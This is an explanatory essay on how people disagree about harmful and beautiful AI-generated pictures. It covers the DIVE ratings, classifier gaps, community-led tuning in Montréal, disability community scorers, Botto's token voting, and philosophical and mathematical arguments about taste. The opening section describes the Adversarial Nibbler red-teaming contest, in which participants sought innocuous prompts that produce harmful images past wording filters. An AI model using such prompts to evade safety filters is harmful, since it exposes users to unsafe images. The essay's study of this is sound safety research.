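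## How far people agree on which pictures are harmful

A company that writes one safety policy for all its users sets a single standard for which pictures are harmful, and people who look at the pictures often disagree with it. The most detailed evidence comes from DIVE, a set of safety ratings that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind released in 2025. Its pictures come from an earlier public contest called Adversarial Nibbler.

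### A public hunt for harmful pictures

Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* describes a contest that anyone could register for. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any they considered unsafe. The organisers wanted harmless-looking prompts that lead to harmful pictures, because filters that check wording tend to miss such prompts.

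*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88 people submitted 1,518 pictures in the first round, from July to October 2023. One person supplied about 37 per cent of them. Website statistics suggest that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

Five professional policy raters then judged each picture. They largely agreed with the participants about sex and violence, but not about stereotypes:

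| Kind of harm | Pictures marked by participants | Pictures marked by at least three policy raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The two columns don't always refer to the same pictures, since a policy rater could choose a different kind of harm than the participant did. The participants were also competing to find failures, which gave them a reason to see harm in doubtful cases. The professionals therefore didn't necessarily overlook 404 real stereotypes. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the two groups had different ideas of what a stereotype is.

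The scoring favoured the professionals' idea of harm. The public chose which pictures to submit, but policy raters decided what counted as a success. A participant earned points for each rater who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, so someone who found a stereotype that the raters didn't recognise earned nothing for it.

### Thirty groups of raters

To build DIVE, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs of prompts and pictures from the contest (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025). Of these, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence. The researchers recruited raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. 707 people took part, according to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), and the researchers excluded the ratings of 70 whose work looked careless. The other 637 each rated about 50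 pairs, so every pair received about 32 ratings.

Raters scored how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought other people would find it, both on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). They could also answer "unsure", pick a type of harm and leave a comment.

Groups of equal size make comparisons easier, but the pool doesn't mirror any country's population. The researchers recruited only in the United States and the United Kingdom, and only people who spoke fluent English, had some education beyond school and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. People who find such pictures unbearable are probably missing from the pool as a result. The ethnic categories are also broad. The "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East, and the "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians.

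### What a reliability of 0.24 means

Two raters can agree often just because most pictures are harmless. Measures of inter-rater reliability correct for this. A common one, Krippendorff's alpha, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful pictures with human-like characters, shows how much correcting for chance matters. Two annotators gave the same label to 96.0 per cent of the pictures, but alpha was only 0.562. These figures imply that annotators assigning the same mix of labels at random would have disagreed on about 9.1 per cent of the pictures. The real annotators disagreed on 4.0 per cent, and 1 − 4.0/9.1 is about 0.56.

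In DIVE, the reliability was 0.24, so the raters disagreed roughly three-quarters as much as they would have by chance. However, Rastogi and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier judges had split. About half of the pairs in the contest data had been called unsafe by at least five of the six judges (the participant and five policy raters), compared with only 11 per cent of the pairs in DIVE. The 0.24 therefore measures agreement on hard cases, and agreement on everyday pictures is probably much higher.

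For comparison, two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) labelled a random sample of 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe. Their agreement was 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. Their task was easier because it had only two possible answers, and two annotators on one project may also have more in common than 637 strangers.

People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some pictures after six months. The two sets of scores agreed at 0.54 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. This is only one person, but it suggests that some of the disagreement in DIVE comes from people who would answer differently on another day.

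### How much a rater's background matters

Rastogi and colleagues compared groups by asking how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher score than a rater from another. The comparisons adjust for the picture's topic and the raters' other characteristics:

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Woman higher than man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black rater higher than White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
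| Aged 18 to 27 higher than aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher scores. The test behind these figures normally counts a tie as half, so 0.55 could mean that the woman's score is higher in 35 per cent of comparisons, the man's is higher in 25 per cent, and they tie in 40 per cent. Guessing a rater's gender from one score would be little more accurate than chance.

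All these differences are statistically significant, even 0.503, because almost 32,000 ratings are enough to detect a difference too small to matter. The gap between Black and White raters is larger. Black raters scored harm to themselves at 1.20 on average, and White raters at 0.77.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared agreement within groups with agreement between them. Black raters aged 18 to 27 stood out most, with a reliability of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. Even in this group, people disagreed a great deal. The researchers call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but their figures show only that background makes some answers more likely, which is not enough for a company to predict what a particular person will find harmful.

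A study of written requests to chatbots found a similar pattern. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 requests were. The content of the requests explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, while race and income had no significant effect on their own.

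### How small differences change verdicts

Safety teams often average three to five ratings per picture, so a small difference between groups of raters can affect whether a picture near the threshold is blocked. Suppose women give a picture 2.1 on average and men 1.9, individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the team blocks anything with an average above 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random woman's score will be higher than a random man's about 55 per cent of the time. A panel of five women will block the picture about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for five men.

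Larger panels widen the gap between women's and men's decisions. A panel of 50 women blocks the picture about 72 per cent of the time, and a panel of 50 men about 28 per cent. Averaging over more raters evens out chance differences in who is on a panel, but not the difference between the groups. Either panel would allow a picture with an average rating of 0.3.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated this with DIVE. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, 100 times. They counted the pairs that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws. The picture in the example above wouldn't count, because the women would flag it while the men passed it in only about a third of draws. The gap between the averages would have to be about three times as wide for it to count.

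South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias pairs that the other raters passed. That is about 6 per cent, which would be a lot of pictures for a large company. For each type of harm, women flagged between 9 and 14 pairs that the other raters passed.

The ethnic figures are less reliable than they look because each ethnic category supplied only about six ratings per pair, so drawing five of them 100 times mostly reuses the same few people. Groups formed at random would also differ from everyone else on some pairs, so the counts would be more informative if compared with those for random groups.

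### What the professionals and the classifiers missed

The researchers also compared the policy raters' majority verdicts with those of two safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters called 24 per cent of the pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard 34 per cent and ShieldGemma 25 per cent. Although these totals are similar, the three often disagreed about individual pairs. All three flagged only 88 pairs and passed 51 per cent, and they split on the remaining 40 per cent or so.

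On bias, they jointly flagged 16 of the 450 pairs and jointly passed 307. To find what they had missed, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two scores and used the most common value for each pair as the public's verdict. By this standard, the policy raters and both classifiers missed a large share of the bias cases. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on sexual and violent pictures, while ShieldGemma did better only on sexual ones.

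The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy raters because the researchers used their votes to choose the pairs, and that choice determined the 24 per cent figure. All five policy raters had passed more than a third of the pairs, which only the contest participant had called unsafe. The public's verdict is also uncertain, since on average only about 15 of the 32 raters gave the most common score. Policy raters who follow written guidelines may also pass a picture they personally find offensive.

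Other evidence confirms that the classifiers miss some harmful pictures. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 pictures that LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma had rated safe, made from prompts written by people who are blind or have dwarfism. About 35 per cent broke guidelines the researchers had developed with disability experts, for example by giving blind people blindfolds or showing adults with dwarfism as children.

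The experts who applied these guidelines agreed well with one another in a test on 100 pictures. Cohen's kappa was 0.97 for pictures about dwarfism and 0.65 for those about blindness. They were specialists working from a list of six specific faults, so their agreement doesn't show how a wider public would vote. But it suggests that people can judge stereotypes consistently when given a concrete description of what to look for.

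### Fear, glitches and bad prompts

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, in 233 comments, many of which were about pictures that the rater had marked as not harmful. Another 168 comments expressed confusion.

Many of DIVE's raters treated poor image quality as harmful. Some found distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distortion as a sign that the person was in pain. The instructions didn't ask about quality, so the raters combined aesthetic and moral judgement on their own, much as developers do when they filter training pictures. Generators now make fewer such mistakes, so some of DIVE's harm ratings may already be out of date.

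The instructions told raters to concentrate on the picture, but some also judged the person behind the prompt, writing that the picture was fine and the prompt was racist. Two people could therefore give the same harmless picture different scores because only one of them objected to the prompt. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate judgments of the picture from judgments of the prompt.

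When Wang and colleagues removed all 350 pairs about sex or gender, women's scores still differed from men's in nearly the same way. A stronger reaction among women to sexualised pictures of women can therefore explain at most part of the gap.

### When a 3 means different things

Some disagreement may come from how raters use the scale. If one rater scores three pictures 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 3 and 4, they rank the pictures identically. But a team that blocks pictures scoring 3 or more would block none using the first rater's scores and two using the second's. Something like this happened in *DisaBench* (2026), a study of written material about disability. Its four raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

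In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined how DIVE's groups used the scale by checking whether policy raters were more likely to flag a picture when a group scored it higher. This link was weakest for Latinx and East Asian groups. For East Asian raters as a whole, flags did not consistently become more likely as scores rose from 1 to 3.

When the researchers replaced the policy raters' verdicts with those of the other members of the public, Black groups came last instead. So which group looks unreliable depends on whose judgement is the standard. A developer who kept only raters who matched the standard would remove many who disagreed with it. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, but they also suggest selecting the most responsive raters within each group, which could also exclude dissenters.

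### Asking a language model to play the raters

Human ratings are expensive. At $22.50 per person, having DIVE's 707 participants rate 1,000 pairs would have cost about $16,000. Rastogi and colleagues therefore tested whether a small version of Google's Gemma model could imitate the groups' ratings. They showed it each prompt and picture and asked for a score from 0 to 4. In some runs, they also told it to take a particular perspective, such as that of a young Black woman.

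They measured success with Kendall's tau, which compares how the model and the people rank pictures. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = share of picture pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in the opposite order

Without a described perspective, tau averaged 0.024, which is close to random. With one, it rose to about 0.23, meaning the order matched in roughly 62 per cent of cases. Adding examples of human ratings made almost no difference.

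Even this modest gain may have come mainly from explaining the rating scale rather than from describing a demographic group. The instructions that described a group also said that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the plain instructions didn't say which end was which. A fair test would explain the scale in both versions and check whether the model's imitation of young Black women matched their ratings better than it matched other people's.

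No imitator could score close to 1 in this test, because each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per pair, and one person's answer is an unreliable estimate of a group's view. Larger models may also do better than the one tested. But *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) warns that automated judges inherit the biases of the narrow human judgements they learned from. If so, a company that replaced its raters with a model could miss the disagreement it wanted to measure.

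### Has any company acted on the ratings?

No company is publicly known to have changed an image generator because of DIVE or similar ratings. Rastogi and colleagues leave that step to future work, and the dataset card says only that developers could use the ratings for training. The card showed 72 downloads in a month, but that number doesn't measure use inside Google, where the researchers work. Google makes its own image generators and could have used the ratings without announcing it.

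Google still puts its own policy first in its published rules. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says that filters check pictures from Imagen, one of the company's generators, against Google's acceptable use policy and other product restrictions.

A company that wanted to follow the ratings would have to decide how to combine them. It could block a picture when the average score across all raters is too high, or when any one group's average is. The second rule is stricter and would block more of the disputed bias pictures. DIVE can't settle the choice, because its raters scored how harmful a picture was and were never asked whether a generator should refuse to make it.

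## What happened when communities set the criteria

In a Montréal project described in *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), residents worked out what to ask about pictures of parks, streets and other public spaces, whereas DIVE's raters answered a question that researchers had written. The residents then judged the pictures by their own criteria, and researchers retrained an image generator on the answers. *LIVS* calls this approach pluralistic alignment, which means building a system to represent several conflicting sets of values instead of one average. Some cities already use generated pictures when they consult residents about new designs, so the values built into a generator can influence how real public spaces are designed.

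### From 634 ideas to six criteria

The researchers contacted 100 community organisations and worked with 30 of them over two years, including a Congolese community centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and several women's groups. They paid the participants. In six workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions. Their responses produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages.

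Researchers and participants merged these into 35 criteria. Another workshop with 18 people, along with 34 interviews, then reduced the list to six:

- **Accessibility:** people of all abilities can use the space, thanks to features such as ramps and tactile paving.
- **Safety:** people are free from crime, hazards and harassment.
- **Comfort:** there is seating, shade, shelter and cleanliness.
- **Invitingness:** greenery or an open layout encourages people to enter and stay.
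- **Inclusivity:** the design excludes nobody and supports cultural and religious needs.
- **Diversity:** the space suits different groups of people and a range of uses.

At another workshop, 24 people wrote 440 prompts in groups that each included two or three residents, a computer scientist and an urban architect. The researchers then used GPT-4o to write about 2,910 more, so only about 13 per cent of the prompts came from the workshop. Still, the residents had far more say over the question than the annotators for earlier reward models did.

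### Eighteen people and 42,235 comparisons

Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and a program kept the four that differed most from one another. After quality checks, 13,462 pictures remained. Eighteen people compared them in pairs on a website. It showed three of the six criteria each time, chosen at random, because early testers had found six at once too tiring. For each criterion, the raters moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle.

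The 18 people made 42,235 comparisons, an average of about 2,300 each. The researchers removed incomplete answers and quality-control items, and used 35,510 comparisons to fine-tune the generator with DPO, a method that trains a model directly on recorded choices.

DPO needs one winner per pair, so the researchers merged the answers on the three criteria by majority vote. Suppose a resident compares pictures of two squares on Safety, Comfort and Accessibility. The left square has better lighting and more benches, and the right one has a ramp. The left square wins two to one, and the generator learns to favour everything about that picture, including the missing ramp.

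Choosing three of the six criteria at random can also change which picture wins. Suppose another resident prefers the left-hand picture on four criteria and the right-hand one on two. Of the 20 possible sets of three criteria, four include both that favour the right-hand picture, so it would win one time in five even if the resident's opinions stayed the same.

Neutral answers didn't count in favor of either picture. Residents gave definite answers about Comfort and Invitingness more often than about Inclusivity, so Inclusivity probably had less weight in training, although nobody chose that weighting.

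### Did the pictures improve?

In a final workshop, 25 people compared pictures from the tuned model with pictures from the original:

| Answer | Comparisons | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model better | 700 | 33.3% | 31.3–35.3% |
| Original model better | 300 | 14.3% | 12.8–15.8% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% | 50.2–54.5% |

*LIVS* reports a total of 2,200, but its three counts add up to 2,100. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) uses 2,100 and provides the intervals.

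The tuned model won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which people had a preference (interval 67.1 to 72.8 per cent), but only 33 per cent of all comparisons. In ten typical comparisons, people would prefer the tuned model in about three and the original in one or two, and would see no clear difference in five. The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that the training usually moved the pictures in the direction residents wanted, but a planner deciding whether to use the tuned model would find the 33 per cent figure more useful because it indicates how often residents would notice an improvement.

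The intervals are probably too narrow. Mushkani calculated them as if the 2,100 answers were independent, but each person gave about 84 of them, and some people may use the neutral option more than others. A correlation of just 0.05 between answers from the same person would widen the interval for neutral answers to roughly 48 to 57 per cent, though the tuned model would still be clearly ahead of the original.

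The tuned model did best on Comfort and Invitingness. It drew clearer walkways and more seating, but didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. In one example, a version tuned only on the Accessibility answers added more stairs when the researchers asked for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms.

This may be because residents could vote only on the pictures they were shown. If neither picture in a pair had a usable ramp, their vote couldn't favor one. Choosing the criteria gave residents little influence over features the model had learned poorly in its original training. Training it on photographs of good ramps, perhaps through a small add-on like those hobbyists make, might have helped more than collecting extra votes.

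### Differences between residents

Most participants slightly preferred the tuned model, but two who had joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people less involved in the project may see its results differently. Two people are too few to settle whether this is true, but if it is, part of the measured improvement may depend on having learned what to look for, and residents who never attended a workshop might notice less of it.

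Some participants with mobility difficulties favoured the tuned model more than other participants did, although one participant with a disability favoured it by a smaller margin. People with mobility difficulties also tended to give the original model's pictures lower scores for Accessibility and Safety, which is plausible because they are more likely to notice a missing ramp or a broken surface. But with 18 annotators, a group defined by both disability and ethnicity may contain only one or two people, so these results can't establish how such groups differ in general.

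Mushkani warns that prompts about safety can produce pictures with police or security guards. These pictures may reassure some residents but make others, whose communities the police treat more harshly, feel less safe.

### What a neutral answer means

Preference training usually discards neutral answers, as it did here. Mushkani argues that these answers are also evidence. If residents can't tell which of two squares is more inclusive, a city has no basis for claiming that the tuned model captures what they mean by inclusive.

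Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), offers several explanations for the neutral answers. A criterion may depend on things that a picture doesn't show. Both pictures may balance different values acceptably. A person may prefer one picture for its comfort and the other for its safety. Or the prompt may be so vague that the pictures look alike. Some evidence supports the last explanation, because pictures made from the workshop's prompts received fewer neutral answers than those made from GPT-4o's.

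Mushkani also checked whether residents gave neutral answers because the pictures were similar or badly drawn. Neutral answers were more common for such pairs, but for Inclusivity and Diversity they remained common even when the pictures were well made and clearly different. He takes this as a sign that residents' values conflict.

Neutral answers are not enough to show that people's values conflict, because each one records only that one person had no preference. If values conflict, one would also expect people to choose opposite pictures. The labelling instructions made neutral answers even harder to interpret, because they told people to leave the slider in the middle both when the pictures were equally good and when neither met the criterion. A neutral answer on Accessibility could therefore mean that both pictures showed good ramps or that neither showed a ramp.

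Annotators also had instructions to judge the space and ignore any people in it. This made sense for a study of urban design, but it excluded one of the most visible signs of Diversity from their judgments. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" would have made the answers far more informative.

Mushkani's practical point is that more training on the remaining answers won't reveal what the residents want. This holds whether the criterion is invisible, the pictures are equally poor or the residents are torn.

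### How much the residents controlled

The Montréal project passes the test of effect, though only modestly, and its result on representation is mixed. The researchers sought out people technology projects often overlook, whom a random sample of the same size would probably have missed. But 18 annotators can't represent a city of about two million, and the researchers recruited participants through organisations, so isolated residents may have had less chance to take part.

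The residents set the criteria and influenced the method, since the researchers changed the website in response to their complaints. But the researchers chose the generator, the training method and the majority vote that merged the six criteria. The project did not bind Stability AI, which made the generator, or any city that might use the tuned version.

Mushkani proposes rules that would give residents more lasting control over how cities use such systems. A city would keep a public register of its criteria, marking which ones people agree on and which remain disputed. Standing panels of residents would update the register and could recommend, but not order, a pause in a system's use. These panels would have more authority than the Montréal participants had. Generated pictures could help people discuss a design, but officials could not present them as proof of public support.

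The proposal also allows discussion, while comparing pictures on a website doesn't. In a related Montréal study, 12 people rated street photographs alone, discussed them in small groups and then agreed on group ratings. Some reinterpreted the criteria or noticed details they had missed. Discussion reduced disagreement on some criteria but didn't remove it all. A vote taken after discussion may therefore produce different training data from the same people's first impressions, and somebody has to decide which to use.

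### Communities as critics

Most community studies of image generators go no further than collecting criticism of finished pictures. A 2023 study by Rida Qadri and colleagues treated people from South Asia as experts on how image generators portray their cultures. Participants described pictures that reflected an outsider's view. This kind of study can identify faults that a general quality score misses, but the participants had no control over how any company trained its models.

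*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* extends the idea by turning a community's judgement into an automatic score. The researchers, some of them from Microsoft and Canva, worked with three disability organisations. Each had chosen 400 real photographs to define how its members wanted to be shown, and grouped them under themes such as education and employment. A group representing blind people in Kenya, for example, wanted pictures of blind students and workers, not just correctly drawn braille displays, because many people there assume that educating a blind child is pointless.

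The researchers made up to 300 pictures for each community with three generators. A leader from each organisation rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers used most of these ratings to train a separate scoring program for each group. They then measured how well different programs ranked new pictures, using Kendall's tau, where a higher value means a closer match with the leader's ranking:

| Community | Human Preference Score v2 | LLaVAScore, a general AI judge | Community's own scorer |
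|---|---|---|---|
| People with vision impairments, Kenya | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Little people, United States | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.50 means that the program and the leader put about 75 per cent of picture pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.22 means 61 per cent. The community scorers did best in all three cases, but their lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Human Preference Score v2, which was trained on what people prefer in general, had almost no relation to how people of short stature in Kenya wanted to be shown.

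In a simulation, the researchers used the community scorers to filter out poor pictures. The scorers let through only 20 to 50 per cent of the pictures that the leaders had rated poor, while keeping 69 to 90 per cent of the good ones. An untrained version of the same AI model let through 95 to 100 per cent of the poor pictures. A company could add such a filter without retraining its generator. Users would then see fewer bad portrayals, though the generator would still produce them.

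All the ratings for a community came from one person, its leader. The researchers defend this because the leaders had first built agreement among members about the photographs. This gives a leader a better claim to speak for the group than an ordinary annotator has, and it avoids averaging conflicting answers. But it hides members' disagreement with the leader, so the scorers represent an organisation's agreed position more than the full range of its members' views. The leaders had authority only within their own communities, because no developer had promised to use the scores.

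### Botto: more tokens, more votes

Botto is an art-making program whose voters can change the rules as well as rate the pictures. The German artist Mario Klingemann created it to find out whether a machine can be an artist, according to Fortune (2025). BottoDAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), governs it through votes tied to digital tokens that anyone can buy. Botto's first work sold for about $325,000 in October 2021, Fortune (2023) reports.

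The program can make up to 70,000 pictures a week. A taste model trained on earlier votes selects 350 of them for people to judge (Yu and Wohl, 2026, *Who Chooses the Artwork?*). At full output, voters see only one in every 200 new pictures.

The new pictures join a pool of 1,050. Voters see two at a time, pick one and spend points on it. According to Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, anyone who logs in gets 100 points a week, and members get one point for each token they keep deposited for the whole round. The picture with the most points goes to auction, and the 349 with the fewest leave the pool.

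Wealth therefore has a large effect on which picture goes to auction. It has less effect on what the program learns because, according to Botto's *FAQ*, every vote counts equally in training, however many points the voter spends. But voters share 40 per cent of the revenue, so they may vote for a picture they expect to sell well instead of one they like more. The taste model can't distinguish the two motives.

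In May 2026, Botto's members voted on a proposal to stop any one account from giving a picture more than 100,000 points, so that a single large holder couldn't decide the result at the last minute. That limit would still have equalled the full weekly allowance of 1,000 people without tokens. According to Botto's *BIP-95* (2026), 62.2 per cent of the tokens cast were against the proposal. Because votes were weighted by tokens, large holders had extra influence over a limit on their own power, and the result doesn't show what most individual members wanted.

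Turnout is hard to establish. *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) puts the community at more than 3,000 people, but that isn't the number who vote each week. Holders used about 3.4 million tokens in the vote on the limit, nearly seven times the minimum required, but a few large holders could account for most of them. Yu and Wohl point out that outsiders can inspect the votes on rules but not the weekly votes on pictures.

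No independent study seems to have measured how voting has changed Botto's style, either. Voting would probably narrow it, because votes influence both the prompts and the taste model that selects the next pictures. If voters repeatedly chose flowers, the program could write more prompts about flowers and then select more of the resulting pictures. Botto's designers add unexpected pictures to counter this. To measure any drift, researchers would need the pictures the taste model rejected as well as those people saw, because a new generator or theme could also change the auctioned works.

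Botto passes the test of effect because votes decide which picture goes to auction in most weeks. In the thirteenth week of each themed period, voting stops and the taste model selects the picture. In May 2026, members approved a trial, proposed by MannyBotto in *BIP-96*, in which the program would also select one of the 20 leading pictures each week. The voters' choice would still go to auction during the trial, but a later vote could make the program's choice official.

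Botto gives participants the most authority of all these cases. Members can vote on the algorithm, the auctions and the voting rules themselves, although Klingemann still acts as the project's artistic and ethical guardian, according to Sleek's *Inside the BottoDAO*. But it does badly on representation, because people can buy more influence. That may be acceptable for an art project whose members share the proceeds, but it would be much harder to defend for a general image generator, where the people harmed by a picture may own no tokens.

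### Consultations by companies

The best-known attempt by a major AI company to let the public write a model's rules is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic used public input to write principles for a language model. No major company is widely known to have run a comparable consultation on image outputs in 2025 or 2026. Midjourney's rating rounds come closest, but voters had no say in what they were asked.

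*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, concludes that people have explored community governance of AI values but not put it into practice. It attributes this to the difficulty of combining many people's values and the poor fit between shared control and centrally run companies. The Montréal researchers ran into the first problem when they had to reduce six criteria to one label. Botto largely avoids the second because its members control the project. Users of a commercial generator would need its owners to give up some control.

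## Whether the public ought to decide

Two arguments might persuade the owners of a commercial generator to give up some control. The first is that public judgement is evidence, so if most people find a picture beautiful, or cruel, they are probably right. The second is that people are entitled to a say over pictures that affect them, even if they judge badly. Elections rest mainly on the second argument, since people can vote without showing that they understand economics. A company may replace the public with better judges if votes matter only as evidence, but not if people are entitled to a say.

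### Who judges beauty well

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume partly accepted the old proverb that there is no disputing about taste. A feeling of beauty describes nothing outside the person who has it, so a thousand people can feel differently about a poem without any of them being mistaken. But nobody applies the proverb when the difference in quality is large. A reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem absurd.

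Hume explained this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume thought works of art also have qualities that tend to please, and some people are better at detecting them. A good judge has keen perception, practice, wide experience of other works, good sense and freedom from prejudice. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges, and he thought few people qualified.

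Most people who rate generated pictures do so in conditions Hume warned against. He wanted judges to return to a work several times, because a first look is hurried and showy beauty pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. Somebody who picks one of two pictures in a few seconds can't find out which one they would tire of. This may partly explain the success of the glossy "AI look".

One remedy is to ask experts, as HPSv3 did when it tested crowd workers against the judgements of professional artists. *Human centered AI art* (Goree, 2026) also favours feedback from people with artistic training, but to improve tools for sorting through pictures rather than to measure beauty. Goree adds that image generators compete directly with commercial artists. An illustrator may therefore have all the practice Hume asks for and still find it hard to judge a generator's pictures without prejudice.

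Experts can also mistake the taste of their own circle for human nature. Hume thought it absurd to consider John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Today, Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is probably much better known than anything Addison wrote. Hume also assumed that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that educated taste in general works like this. His *Distinction* (1979) draws on 1960s surveys that asked French people which subjects could make a beautiful photograph. People with little schooling were more likely than highly educated people to accept a first communion, and less likely to accept cabbages. Bourdieu concluded that family and school teach some people to admire a picture's form over its subject, and that this taste marks them as members of a higher class. Caldas Vianna, who applies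 the idea to image ratings, quotes Bourdieu's remark that taste "classifies the classifier". On this view, the choices of a panel of professional artists mostly reflect what art schools teach, and a vote on Discord mostly reflects what Discord users like.

Bourdieu's findings are a good reason to ask who the judges are. They don't prove that trained judges are wrong, because people can learn from their families or schools to notice real qualities. In Hume's story, the skill at tasting wine runs in the family, and the tasters are proved right when the barrel is emptied and the key is found. Nobody has found a comparable way to check judgments of beauty.

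Immanuel Kant argued in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that nobody can prove that something is beautiful. He distinguished between liking something, such as a wine, and calling it beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that a judgement of beauty rests on a pleasure that doesn't depend on wanting the object, and that whoever makes the judgement claims it holds for everyone. Somebody who calls a building beautiful therefore demands that others agree but can't prove it to them. Kant wrote that there is "no science of the beautiful". A vote can't supply the proof either, since a person who feels nothing in front of the building won't start to feel its beauty because a hundred others praise it.

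Kant expected people to agree about beauty because he thought that it sets imagination and understanding into "free play", and does so in the same circumstances in everyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) describes his argument as having "debatable success". Scholars also dispute what the demand for agreement means. Many think it means that other people ought to agree, but Harbin argues in *Universality Without Normativity* that Kant was describing what it is like to judge something beautiful, without placing anyone under an obligation.

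Developers seldom observe Kant's distinction between liking a picture and judging it beautiful. LAION asks people how much they like a picture, while Midjourney asks which picture is "more beautiful". Botto's voters share the revenue from sales, so they may not be disinterested. But even an ideal vote on beauty would show only how many people felt the pleasure, not that the others were wrong.

### When a majority is good evidence

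There is also a mathematical argument for trusting a crowd, even if its members are only slightly better than chance. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785, and it is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and that an odd number of people, n, vote independently. If each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

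P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right in 16.6 per cent of cases and exactly two in 40.8 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. The advantage grows with the number of voters, but so does the damage if they are worse than chance:

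| Voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The theorem requires voters to make their mistakes independently. Suppose the 101 voters fall into five groups of about equal size, each copying a different critic. If each critic is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 59 per cent of the time, because there are only five separate opinions. People who rate generated pictures don't usually copy one another so directly, but many use the same websites and have seen the same kinds of picture. If they also share a weakness for attractive faces, extra votes will repeat the error instead of cancelling it.

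Voters must also be right more often than not. Most people might be wrong at first sight about Hume's showy pictures, which please initially and then lose their appeal. In such cases, a small panel of good judges could do much better than a crowd. The majority of five independent judges who are each right 75 per cent of the time will be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the 101 ordinary voters. But 1,001 ordinary voters would do better still, so expertise doesn't always justify ignoring the public.

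Most importantly, the question must have a right answer. Some questions about pictures do, such as whether a hand has six fingers or whether a wheelchair could get up a ramp, and a majority vote is good evidence on these. Even Hume accepted that many differences of taste are blameless. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid's love poetry at 20, Horace at 40 and the historian Tacitus at 50, and nobody could say which age was right. If a preference for gloomy or cheerful portraits is like this, a 60 per cent vote for cheerful ones shows only that 60 per cent of people prefer them.

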